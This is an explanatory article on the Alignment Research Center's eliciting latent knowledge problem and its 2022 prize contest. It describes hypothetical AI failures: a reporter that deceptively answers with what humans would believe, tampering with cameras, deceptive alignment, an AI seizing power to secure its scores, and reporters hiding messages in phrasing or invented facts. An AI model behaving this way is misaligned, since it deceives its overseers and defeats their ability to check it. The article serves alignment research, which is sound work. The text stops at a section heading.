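# The Alignment Research Center's eliciting latent knowledge program and its 2022 prize contest

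## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. During training, a machine learning model can learn facts about the world that never appear in its output. The problem is how to train the model to report those facts when asked, even when no person could check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem and gave it its first long treatment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021).

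Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in 2021. He had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to METR's profile *Paul Christiano*. He worked with Mark Xu at ARC and Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. ARC's stated mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests, and its theory team does mostly pen-and-paper research toward that goal. ARC also had an evaluations team, ARC Evals, which tested what AI models could do. In 2023 that team became a separate nonprofit, METR, and the theory team kept the ARC name.

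### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with a hypothetical example. A diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and computer-operated machinery. The right combination of moves can stop even a very skilled robber, but no person knows how to find those combinations, so the owner trains an AI to do it.

The core of the AI is a predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People watch predicted videos and judge how good each outcome looks, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure tries many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted video this second model scores highest.

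The search selects plans that produce video people like, without measuring whether the diamond is safe. A safe diamond produces such video, but so does a fake diamond or a camera that no longer shows the room. Scott Alexander (2022), in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, imagines a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The AI may have predicted the whole theft correctly, but the search would still select the plan because people approve of the picture. Christiano and colleagues recommend more cameras, which would help, but a clever enough plan could defeat those too. The owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

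Asking the AI looks more promising, because the predictor must in some sense register the theft. It correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond on a pedestal. With the diamond gone, that prediction would be wrong if the lens were clear, so something in the predictor's computation takes account of the photograph in front of it. One correct prediction would not prove this, since a program that always predicted "diamond on pedestal" would also get this scene right. The inference depends on the predictor being accurate over many plans, including those where the tampering fails and the camera shows an empty pedestal.

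The missing fact is also easy to understand, because people know what it means for a camera not to show what is in front of it. If they could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without learning how the robbery worked.

### Two reporters with the same score

To ask the question, the developers add a second output to the network. Christiano and colleagues call this output the reporter. It reads the predictor's activations, the numbers the network computes while making a forecast, and answers questions about the world in ordinary language.

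The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy scenes. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI may sometimes try to tamper with the camera, but only in ways that anyone would notice. People write down the right answers, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match. The hope is that a reporter that answers honestly about these scenes will also answer honestly about scenes that people cannot follow.

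At least two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator estimates what a person would believe after seeing the predicted video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

An example with invented numbers shows where the direct translator and the human simulator differ. Suppose the developers train on 1,000 scenes that people can check. In 900 the diamond stays put, and in 100 a clumsy robber takes it in plain view or hangs a coat over the camera on the way. The direct translator answers correctly in all 1,000. The human simulator does too, because people's beliefs about these scenes are correct. The developers then let the full-strength AI run the vault, and in 20 scenes it picks a plan in which the diamond is stolen but the camera still shows it in place.

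| Reporter | 1,000 checkable scenes | 20 tampered scenes, marked against the truth | The same 20, marked by a person watching the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 right | 20 right | 0 right |
| Human simulator | 1,000 right | 0 right | 20 right |

The last column shows why the developers cannot simply add hard scenes to the training set. The people labelling them would write "the diamond is there" for all 20, so the human simulator would score 1,020 and the direct translator 1,000, and training would favour the human simulator. One labelling mistake in the easy scenes has the same effect on a smaller scale. If a labeller misses one theft, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 999.

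Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside, because they see several plausible ways to reduce them and because an honest reporter and a dishonest one would fit even perfect labels equally well. Training could then produce either reporter, depending on what sort of solution it tends to find, and nobody can guarantee that it will produce the honest one. Most of the proposals in their report are attempts to favour the honest reporter, with richer training data or with penalties on the reporter's inner workings.

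The same gap exists in systems without a camera. Alexander gives the example of a language model, trained to continue text, that is asked what happens if you break a mirror. It may well answer "seven years of bad luck", because people often write that, even if it would call the idea a superstition when asked directly. Correcting it with examples is difficult for the same reason as in the vault case, because the examples fit "say what is true" and "say what the person marking this thinks is true" equally well.

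### Bayes nets

To reason about what a reporter might do, one needs some picture of what goes on inside the predictor. Christiano and colleagues use a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. For variables x₁ to xₙ, the probability of a complete state of affairs is the product

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ),

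where the parents of a variable are those with an arrow leading into it. In a very small net for the vault, "diamond on the pedestal" and "photograph over the lens" would both point to "camera shows a diamond".

The predictor takes the first part of the video and the actions as given, computes probabilities for the values of all its other variables, and uses them to predict the second part of the video. If it predicts a diamond on screen because a robber will cover the lens, those probabilities must represent the covering somewhere. The people reason from the video to a belief about the diamond using their own net, which has different variables.

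If *z* stands for everything the predictor has inferred, the direct translator applies a function to *z* that gives each variable in the human net the value it ought to have, and answers from those values. The human simulator discards all of *z* except the two parts of the video and the actions, then reasons as a person would, so the variables get the values the person would have settled on.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the predictor assigns a 99% chance to theft, while a person believes that only one good-looking video in 1,000 hides a theft. When asked how likely it is that the diamond is safe, the direct translator answers 1% and the human simulator answers 99.9%. Both calculate correctly, but the human simulator uses a net that lacks the relevant facts.

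Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are messier than a Bayes net. They still consider this case because they want a training method that works in every case anyone can describe, and a predictor could happen to reason with a Bayes net. They also doubt that messiness would make honesty easier to train.

### When the concepts do not line up

The direct translator needs a dictionary from the predictor's variables to the human ones, which is sometimes simple. A person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every position (x, y, z) in space, recording what is there. The reporter could then search the positions until it finds the diamond, check which of the person's descriptions covers that position, and answer accordingly.

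Christiano and colleagues give a more exact example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain changes in the counts by objects they have named. One of these, D, has size 5 and moves diagonally. To find the probability that a D is at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all grid histories in which the matching pattern of cells is there. The human simulator converts the histories into counts and infers what a person would infer from the counts alone. The correct translation between objects and cell patterns can be written down in this example, so it is clear which reporter answers correctly.

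An ontology is the set of things and categories that a model or person uses to describe the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when the predictor's ontology does not line up with ours, and ontology identification is the task of finding the correspondence between them. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement accompanying the 2021 report, describes this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

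In the standard example of a mismatch between human and AI concepts, people think in terms of solid objects while the AI represents the world as atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but do not think it likely. An AI might also predict events from large social patterns without representing what an individual person wants. They worry most about a predictor whose workings do not break down into concepts a person would recognise. They point to language models, where researchers could identify some of the internal structure but could not identify much of the rest.

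The worry is older than ARC. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considered an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. Christiano and colleagues call this the first write-up of ontology identification they know of. An entry on the forum LessWrong, *ontology identification*, already used diamonds as an example. An AI whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds will take control of its own webcam and show itself pictures. Its designers can instead try to define diamonds in the AI's own terms, but those terms may change, for instance when an AI that started with atomic physics discovers nuclear physics.

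ELK is broader than ontology identification because a trained predictor might do more than reason in an unfamiliar Bayes net. For example, it might train smaller models of its own while working on a forecast, and those could hold knowledge that a reporter built for the outer model would miss. Christiano and colleagues started with ontology identification because it looked like the simplest hard case, and they were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

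### Plain questions, and what counts as knowing

ARC's formal goal is a method that can take any model someone could train for some task, and change the model and its training so that it can also answer questions. Training must take about as many resources as before, and the new model must run about as fast and do the original task about as well. It must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

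The Alignment Research Center limited its goal to what it calls narrow ELK, which means getting honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. Whether the diamond is in the room is one such question. If an AI has assembled an object atom by atom, whether the object grew on a strawberry plant is also a straightforward question, but whether it counts as a strawberry is not.

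ARC wants such answers to give the reason that things look normal. Suppose the AI describes the world in terms of constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago. The AI should say yes if the chair has simply stood there. If somebody swapped it for a carefully chosen copy, "it is the same chair and nothing happened" is plainly false, however strange the method of swapping. Narrow ELK does not require the AI to explain that method or to teach people concepts they lack. Narrow ELK would miss some dangers, such as an advertisement that slowly changes a person's values by means the person could not recognise as manipulation.

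Even plain questions can get wrong answers. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that puts the AI in a simulated world permanently. The predictor might then reuse its diamond variable for the simulated diamond, because the real one no longer affects anything it will observe. A reporter that translated the variable faithfully would answer that the diamond is safe. Asking whether the AI is in a simulation should still get a true answer, since the predictor can reuse the variable this way only if it represents the fact that the AI will not leave. A reporter can pass on only what the predictor tracks, and training rewards the predictor for tracking what shows up in its observations.

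The problem depends on what it means for a model to "know" something, which Christiano and colleagues do not define. They instead use three working tests to decide whether a bad answer counts against a training method. First, the model must understand the question, and they treat being able to predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case as sufficient evidence that it does. Second, its answer must be clearly wrong about something concrete. Third, the model must know that the answer is wrong, which is most likely when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event but denies that the event happened.

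An appendix makes the last test stricter. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably correlate with the fact in question, and that correlation should account for part of the model's accuracy. The model's output should also fit the actual world much better than a world in which the false answer were true. The vault example meets this condition if the question is whether the camera shows the room. If the lens had been clear, the model's prediction of a diamond on its pedestal would have been badly wrong.

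A model could pass the test for understanding without grasping what "gone" refers to. It might predict that people who are told "the camera is hacked and the robber has the diamond" will say the diamond is gone, because people tend to accept what they are told. Christiano and colleagues concede that they cannot say how to check their criteria in an arbitrary case, and they rely on human judgment instead. In 2021 they thought this was good enough to work with, because every method they had examined failed in cases like the stolen diamond, where hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew.

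## Why did the Alignment Research Center make it its central problem?

Before ELK, Christiano spent several years working on methods that use AI to help people supervise AI. By 2021 he had concluded that the hardest obstacles would remain even if those methods worked as well as anyone hoped.

### From better supervision to latent knowledge

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes a series of proposals, each of which he judged insufficient once he could tell a plausible story of how it would fail. The simplest is to train an AI on human judgments of predicted video, as the SmartVault's owner does. This fails when the AI finds plans whose real effects people cannot see.

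The natural fix is to give people AI assistants. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer those, and a new model learns to imitate the combined result. The new model then assists with harder questions. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, which gives each an incentive to point out what the other omits. Both methods depend on breaking a hard judgment into pieces small enough for a person to check.

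Until mid-2017 Christiano thought that something like iterated amplification might work without many big changes. In the comments under *My research methodology* he recalls discussing a hard case at a workshop in about 2016, in which a model translates between two languages and its supervisors know only one of them. A model can learn to translate from a large amount of text, but the learning may not divide into pieces that assistants can handle. The intermediate results are too large for a model to memorise and take too much computation to work out again for each question. By early 2018 he thought the approach needed another basic ingredient.

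*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) described the difficulty more generally. Anyone can check a model's prediction of what Alice will say next. The model may also represent what Alice is thinking, because that helps it predict her words, but nobody can directly check a report of her thoughts. Christiano also described a forerunner of the human simulator, a model that answers each question with whatever would most please the person training it.

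Christiano feared that people who ignored such knowledge and relied only on what they could check would lose out to AIs that used everything they knew. He compared this to running a company entirely on experiments with easily measured results. The company would let its code decay and use up its customers' goodwill, because neither shows up in the measurements.

His next proposal was imitative generalization. Developers would search for changes to people's understanding of the world that let people, with AI help, predict as well as an opaque model does. People would then have the AI's knowledge themselves. But the understanding that predicts best might not include the concepts of diamonds or robbers, so people could use it to forecast the video and still not know whether the diamond was safe. The proposal thus ran into the problem of ontology identification again. Christiano and colleagues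 therefore assumed, for the sake of argument, that debate and amplification would work, and studied the problems that would remain.

### Turning honest answers into a safe goal

An AI that answers honestly still needs a goal, and Christiano and colleagues chose ELK partly because they could see how it would fit into a solution to outer alignment, the problem of finding a reward that people would be happy for a powerful AI to maximise. In their deliberately silly example, making cakes turns out to be the most efficient way to train a very intelligent system, and developers score the cakes made by an AI called Cakey from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is clever enough, it launches a coup and forces people to rate its cakes 10 forever.

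The plan is to obtain the skills Cakey would have learned without training an AI to pursue cake scores:

1. Developers use imitative generalization and amplification to search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistants make cakes as delicious as Cakey's.
2. The most helpful instructions may be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". A solution to ELK connects the simulation to things people care about, such as whether the people in it are alive.
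3. The assisted person uses the simulation and the translation to score possible futures. High scores go to futures in which people are safe, still have their options open and can decide later what they want.
4. Developers train a reward model on these scores and use it to train a new AI, which they hope will be aligned.

Christiano and colleagues expected problems at every step of the plan. After looking at the more obvious hard cases, they judged that much of the difficulty was in the translation.

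Scoring an AI's actions seems to require far more than answers about diamonds, since those actions could matter for centuries. ARC proposes delegating the judgment to future people. People can use plain facts about the next 24 hours, such as whether they got fed, to judge which possible version of themselves they would rather trust tomorrow. The AI predicts whom that future person would trust next, and continues through a long chain. It then picks the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like most. Nobody today has to know what a good distant future looks like, and ELK has to supply only ordinary facts at each link.

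An AI could cheat by making its future judges easy to please. Christiano and colleagues would have people in one possible future judge a different one, so that the AI gains nothing by changing the people in the future being judged. For subtler influence, such as an advertisement that slowly changes a person's values, they would compare many futures that look equally good in advance. If the person ends up devoted to paperclips after one advertisement but none of the others, that outcome should count for little. To make this comparison, the AI would have to say what would have happened otherwise, including what an adversary might have done. They acknowledge that this could remain an open problem even after someone solves ELK.

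Even with a perfect reward, an AI could be deceptively aligned, behaving well in training because that earns reward and then seeking power once people deploy it. This is a problem of inner alignment, which means getting a trained AI to pursue the goal it was rewarded for. Christiano and colleagues argue only that ELK and deceptive alignment both require a way to favour an honest model over another that scores equally well in training, so the same techniques would probably apply. They had no worked-out method for deceptive alignment, the harder problem. They also thought their best practical techniques for ELK would almost certainly fail in models large enough to run optimizers of their own, which would include a deceptively aligned AI.

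ARC also had practical reasons for the choice. The optimists it had spoken to expected either that honest answers would be easy to get, or that AIs too weak to raise the problem would help solve alignment first. None of them was content with a world in which AIs built a factory in Tanzania and people could not tell whether it was making weapons to kill them. Theoretical work could help in either case by showing researchers what to measure and where existing methods would stop working. Working on ELK also let ARC put off disputes about human values, decision theory and the nature of agency until a concrete case required an answer.

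### A round of builder and breaker

ARC's method is a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker looks for a possible world where the strategy fails.

In a SmartVault round, the builder might propose training the reporter on scenes that people can label with confidence. The breaker then describes a world in which the predictor and the people reason with different Bayes nets. The builder says that training should produce the direct translator in that world, and the breaker answers that it could produce the human simulator instead.

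The builder can still challenge the breaker's world by asking for details and looking for a contradiction. If the builder finds one, the breaker has to look for another world. Christiano once found a contradiction in a story of his own. To defeat imitative generalization, he had imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms, but a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He then gave the AI a mixture of shortcuts and unfamiliar concepts instead, and imitative generalization failed in the same way. If the builder cannot find a contradiction, the strategy has failed and the builder needs a new one.

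The breaker can use an unlikely failure, as long as the reporter's answer is plainly wrong and the model has the knowledge to answer correctly. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a good counterexample. Replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years is not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond is still there. ARC also ignored reporters that answer correctly except in 2022, when they say "banana", because it expected ordinary methods of discouraging needless complexity to eliminate them.

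Both sides can leave their proposals vague as long as they could make them precise on request. The breaker first tries to defeat a family of strategies at once. If that is difficult, the builder fills in more detail, which gives the breaker more to attack. ARC hoped to end up with a strategy that works on paper and is ready for experiments. Failing that, it hoped for a test case that defeats every known strategy and makes people doubt that ELK is possible.

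### The case for the worst case

Christiano and colleagues dropped a strategy if it failed in even one far-fetched case, mainly because they worried that there would be no time to develop another later. A method that relies on people outsmarting an AI might work until the AI reached human level, then fail soon afterwards with little warning. They wanted a method that would keep working however large the models became and whatever they learned.

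Christiano also thinks the worst case may be easier to work on. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also use toy examples, because the method has to work in every case, including those. He compares this approach to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret before they had exact definitions of security.

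One commenter on *My research methodology* doubted that this saves time. Finding a single failure may be quick, but a method passes only if there is no plausible story in which it fails, and showing that could require understanding its behaviour after all. Christiano expected convincing arguments rather than a proof of safety, some years of failed attempts to break the method, and then a great deal of practical work. Experiments would have to show, for example, whether the aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as the unaligned one. He expected investment in applied work to exceed investment in theory by orders of magnitude, and he saw perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights.

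### What the authors expected in 2021

In *My research methodology*, Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks as if it works, meaning that nobody can tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. In the ELK report that December, he gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change ARC's picture of the problem. Not all of his co-authors shared these estimates.

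Christiano and his colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to a solution, or at least to understanding what made the problem so difficult. Christiano gave a 25% chance to a more ambitious outcome, one that would change the overall picture.

ARC's researchers were encouraged by their progress. They had first thought the core difficulty was finding any training objective that favours the direct translator over the human simulator. Several of their ideas now seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem, and they were no longer sure that a fundamental obstacle existed. Christiano also thought that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often yield either a solution or a clear account of why there is none. He said his 50% estimate rested on "a soup of optimistic intuitions" and thought it would be crazy to be confident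 on that basis.

### Is the standard unrealistic, or impossible?

Many people object that real neural networks do not reason with tidy Bayes nets. Christiano replies that he has seen no alignment scheme that needs complexity to work. A bigger, messier model is more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable in every part. This is a good reason to distrust a method that fails in the simple case, but a weaker reason to discard it, because it might fail only on predictors that nobody will ever build.

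Christiano and colleagues accept some of this. If they were given a powerful AI at short notice, they would use many of the ideas for which they found counterexamples. They also allow that the messiness of real networks could delay failure. A method that breaks down at a billion parameters in a pure Bayes net might work up to a trillion in a real network.

Other critics told Christiano that his task was impossible because any algorithm must go badly wrong under some conditions. He had not yet seen a good argument for this. If it were true, he expected that researchers could identify a particular hard case and explain what causes the failure, which he would consider a valuable result.

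AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment nonprofit, thought Christiano's approaches to outer alignment merely obscured the core difficulties. He was not yet convinced that a deep core difficulty existed.

Nate Soares of MIRI applied the complaint to ELK in July 2022, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. He imagines someone scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scans give a decent understanding of vision up to the primates, but the tools no longer suffice once one species invents language and abstract mathematics. A reporter could fall behind an AI in the same way. To keep up, it would need great abilities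 of its own, and its developers would have to keep it honest through the same sudden change.

Soares adds that the new abilities might not come from gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network. He compares this to people, who get much of what they can do from culture and not from their genes. Training might then be unable to correct the AI quickly. He concludes that the plan is "assuming its way out from under the hard problem".

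Soares's criticism is that work on ELK skips the problem he thinks matters most, not that ELK has no worst-case solution. He wrote it as an imagined conversation with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals in important ways.

Christiano replied that he had considered AIs that gain abilities by searching internally, by reasoning about how to think, or by designing new algorithms. Some of these raised real problems, but none looked fatal to him. He wanted Soares to describe a particular computation on which a reporter would fail. The two disagree about whether a danger that nobody can yet describe in detail should count against a research plan. In ARC's game such a danger doesn't count, because the breaker has to describe the world in which the strategy fails.

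### Is it a separate problem, and is it new?

ARC places no limits on how the predictor reasons, but assumes that it knows about the diamond. One can object that this presupposes that the predictor shares concepts with us. If nothing in the predictor naturally corresponds to a diamond, there may be no fact about which translation into human concepts is right.

Christiano and colleagues concede that they cannot say what the translation is in general, "or even why we should expect" one to exist. They reason that the predictor and the person both predict well because each one's model corresponds in some way to the same reality, so a translation could go from the predictor's model to reality and from there to the person's model. For now they work with examples such as the Game of Life, where the right translation is clear. These examples are enough to reject a strategy that fails on them, but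 if a strategy passed them all, the lack of a general account of the translation would again be an objection.

Christiano and colleagues consider ELK extremely close to interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, because researchers could try to read what the predictor believes directly from the network. If a single neuron represented "there is a diamond in the room", either a researcher or a trained reporter could find it fairly easily. In the worst cases, though, the correct translation is more complicated than the predictor itself, and researchers could easily end up finding whatever structure they were looking for. They would need rules for choosing between interpretations, and anyone who could state those rules fully would have a plausible solution to ELK. The main difference Christiano and colleagues see is that interpretability researchers usually study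 existing networks, while ARC wanted a method for any network.

ARC acknowledges that the underlying problem is old, and says that readers who think ELK is important should give significant credit to researchers at MIRI, who were interested in it long before ARC was. ARC considers it essentially the same as the "pointers problem" discussed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, which concerns what the variables in an agent's model correspond to in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had also described essentially the human simulator failure, though he was more concerned with mistakes in the training labels, which ARC mostly set aside.

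ARC claimed to add a more precise account of the problem, of possible approaches and of why it appears hard. It also tied the problem to models trained by gradient descent, whereas earlier writers had often discussed agents in general. This let outsiders propose specific training strategies and ARC answer with specific counterexamples, which is how the contest in early 2022 worked.

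## How did the prize contest work, and what did it pay?

ARC opened the contest in early January 2022, a few weeks after publishing the ELK report. Entrants played the builder and ARC's researchers played the breaker. The rules are in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022).

### The rules

ARC offered $5,000 for any strategy that survived every counterexample it had described, and $50,000 for a strategy that was new to ARC and looked promising enough, or that took a new idea to break. It could also pay amounts in between for promising ideas it had already considered, and for entries that supplied a new counterexample or clarified another part of the problem.

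ARC could add to the list of counterexamples during the contest. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could post the idea with credit and explain how it failed. Later entries then had to handle that counterexample too, so an idea that could have won $5,000 in January might win nothing in February. People could enter more than once, but ARC guaranteed only the prize their best single entry would have won.

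ARC admitted that the rules were not fully precise, and it awarded prizes at its own discretion. To reduce the uncertainty for entrants, it invited them to email a rough outline first and promised to try to tell them whether the idea might qualify.

ARC first planned to judge entries as they arrived until the end of January, and to stop earlier or later depending on how many came in. In the comments under *Prizes for ELK proposals* on LessWrong, one reader objected that people might put in the work and then find the contest closed. ARC later set the deadline at 15 February. According to another comment, the official cut-off was "before I check my email on the 16th", usually around 10 a.m. Pacific time.

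### Why a strategy that fails could still win

ARC did not ask entrants for a strategy with no counterexample, because it knew of none itself. A proposal only had to force the breaker to describe something new about the world to defeat it. ARC said a major purpose of the contest was to support people while they learned the problem well enough to contribute, so it also paid for ideas it had already had.

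Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy and a member of ARC's board, encouraged people to enter in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). He wrote that the contest existed mostly to find researchers for ARC to potentially hire, when its staff was just Christiano and Xu. He thought newcomers could manage it because they had to make only one plausible move in the game, even if it failed as earlier moves had. He also expected most entrants to spend more than half their time working out the rules.

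Some ideas failed because of problems already described in the ELK report. One person suggested rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people can recognise. A reply under *Prizes for ELK proposals* pointed out that the report covered this case. The most accurate predictor might use concepts that nobody understands, and developers who ruled those out would be outcompeted by developers who allowed them.

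For other entries, the prize depended on how much more ARC had to assume to defeat them. Many people proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that helped a second AI with some task. A dishonest reporter could pass information to the second AI by varying its phrasing. ARC thought this trick would essentially always be available, so it gave an honorable mention to proposals that failed this way. Other versions blocked the simple trick, and to defeat them ARC had to suppose that the reporter could hide its message in made-up facts about things people could not check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded those entries prizes even though they also failed.

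### The standard hard case

ARC combined its counterexamples into one imagined situation. A new strategy had to work there, or its author had to argue that some feature of the situation was impossible or contradicted another. The predictor and the people reason with different Bayes nets, as in the ELK report. The people already have AI assistants that run experiments and evaluate arguments for them, but there is only so much computing power for training the assistants, and the predictor still represents facts that the people miss. The Alignment Research Center then adds these features:

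- The predictor is huge but simple to describe, in the way that a few physical laws can describe an enormous simulation.
- Honest translation is complicated to specify and slow to run, because a single human concept may depend on a large share of the predictor's variables.
- Simulating a human is cheap. The people asking questions cannot think of any that would make it expensive, though the designer of a training method might.
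- A model can sometimes work out what people will believe before it works out what is true.
- Some tampering looks normal to people, and nothing they do afterwards can expose it. A convincing simulation may have replaced both the camera feed and the controls.
- This undetectable tampering has nothing in common, as far as people can tell, with the tampering they are able to catch.

The breaker can make most of these gaps as large as they like. If, to use invented figures, the direct translator takes 1,000 seconds to answer a question and the human simulator takes one, a penalty on running time would favour the human simulator. If an entrant made translation 10,000 times faster, the penalty would favour the direct translator in this world, but the breaker could switch to a world where translation took a billion seconds before the speed-up. A strategy must therefore favour honesty in a way that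 does not depend on the size of the gap.

ARC also told entrants that it would usually attack a proposal by assuming that the model does whatever scores best under the proposed training, even if the model has to reason about the scoring to do so. The entrant had to explain why training would not produce such a model, or why the proposal would work anyway.

ARC advised anyone proposing a regularizer to have at least one concrete case with all the listed features in which the regularizer favoured the direct translator. It suspected that better training data alone could not solve the problem and that the training score would have to depend on the model's internal structure. It held strategies that looked only at behaviour to a higher standard.

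### What ARC paid

When ARC announced the contest, it also announced four retroactive prizes for proposals people had already made. It then judged all the proposals it had received before 14 January as a first round. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards.

| Round | Recipient | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Retroactive | David Dalrymple | $5,000 |
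| Retroactive | Ramana Kumar | $3,000 |
| Retroactive | John Maxwell | $2,000 |
| Retroactive | Yonadav Shavit | $1,000 |
| First | Sam Marks | $20,000 |
| First | Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | $10,000 |
| First | "P", who asked to remain anonymous | $10,000 |
| First | Scott Viteri | $10,000 |
| First | Jacob Hilton | $10,000 |
| First | Jacob Hilton and Holly Mandel | $5,000 |
| First | Maria Shakhova | $5,000 |

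ARC says eight people won in the first round, but its list names seven. The listed sums add up to the full $70,000, so ARC probably miscounted the people rather than omitted an award. It would also have paid Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible as a board member. He estimated he had spent 20–30 hours in all.

Dalrymple gave part of his prize to Viteri. In a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Viteri. He calculated Viteri's share using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds half the value if he joins second and nothing if he joins first, so his average share is a quarter, or $1,250. Dalrymple believed that ARC had paid Viteri this amount.

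The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes totaled $250,000, or about $7,800 each on average. About 16% of proposals won a prize, and 28% received some money. ARC apparently did not think any entry deserved the full $50,000, since the largest award it announced was $20,000.

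The $274,000 almost certainly includes the first round. ARC gives it as the total for January and February, and five of the seven first-round winners appear again in the final list. ARC's 2022 tax return also supports this. Intellispect's *Alignment Research Center*, a summary of that return, lists grants of $183,000 to individuals in the United States, $74,000 to recipients abroad and $5,000 to a domestic organization, for a total of $262,000. If the first round had been extra, the prizes would have totaled $344,000, far more than ARC gave away that year.

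The final count probably leaves out the retroactive prizes, because awards of $2,000 and $3,000 do not fit either of its categories. Adding them would bring the total to $285,000. The tax return does not exactly match the total with or without them. ARC may have paid some prizes in another year, or some winners may have declined them, but the return does not break the grants down by purpose.

The $262,000 in grants was about 18% of ARC's spending in 2022. ARC also hosted a one-week retreat for prizewinners. It offered prizes again in 2023, for a mathematical problem about matrix completion, according to Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center*.

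ARC named no sponsor when it announced the contest or the results, and the prize money most likely came from its general budget. ARC received almost $4.5 million in contributions in 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended a $265,000 grant to ARC, dated March 2022, the month after entries closed. The amount is close to the cost of the prizes, but the grant was for general support. ARC also received $1.25 million in 2022 from the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that year. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said that it had not spent most of this money and intended to return it, which it did by 2024, minus legal and administrative expenses.

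### How ARC judged the entries

ARC gave prizes to entries that it thought survived all the listed counterexamples. It warned that a proposal could be valuable without winning, because many interesting ideas did not survive them. ARC also admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly inconsistent standards between the first and second halves of the contest. It expected it had made plenty of mistakes and said it did not have time to correct them.

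ARC found some entries difficult to judge, including proposals to penalize a reporter for using too many of the predictor's activations. ARC could break the basic version with a counterexample that was technically different from one in the ELK report but had the same structure, and it was unsure whether such an entry had earned a prize. Most of these entries had other components that required a more complex counterexample, so ARC seldom had to decide.

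Prizes appear to have become harder to win after the first round. If the 197 proposals include the 30 from the first round, and each line in the first-round list counts as one prize, then 23% of first-round proposals won, with an average prize of $10,000. After that, 15% won, with an average of $7,200. Stricter judging, weaker entries or a longer list of counterexamples that proposals had to overcome could explain the drop.

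ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the proposals, and several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before. But most explored approaches ARC had also considered, and entrants arrived at the same ideas as one another more often than it had expected. ARC sorted the prizewinning proposals by strategy and listed 29 people or teams, counting Karnofsky twice because he appears under two strategies. Sixteen of the 29 had proposed some version of training a reporter to be useful to another AI.

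## Can training on answers alone make the reporter honest?

The simplest strategies treat the reporter as a black box. Developers choose the questions, the people who label the answers and the rule for scoring them, and hope that only an honest reporter scores well. To defeat such a strategy, the breaker describes a dishonest reporter that scores at least as well as the direct translator. In ARC's standard hard case, simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating honestly, so training could easily produce the simulator.

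### Labels from the person who planned the theft

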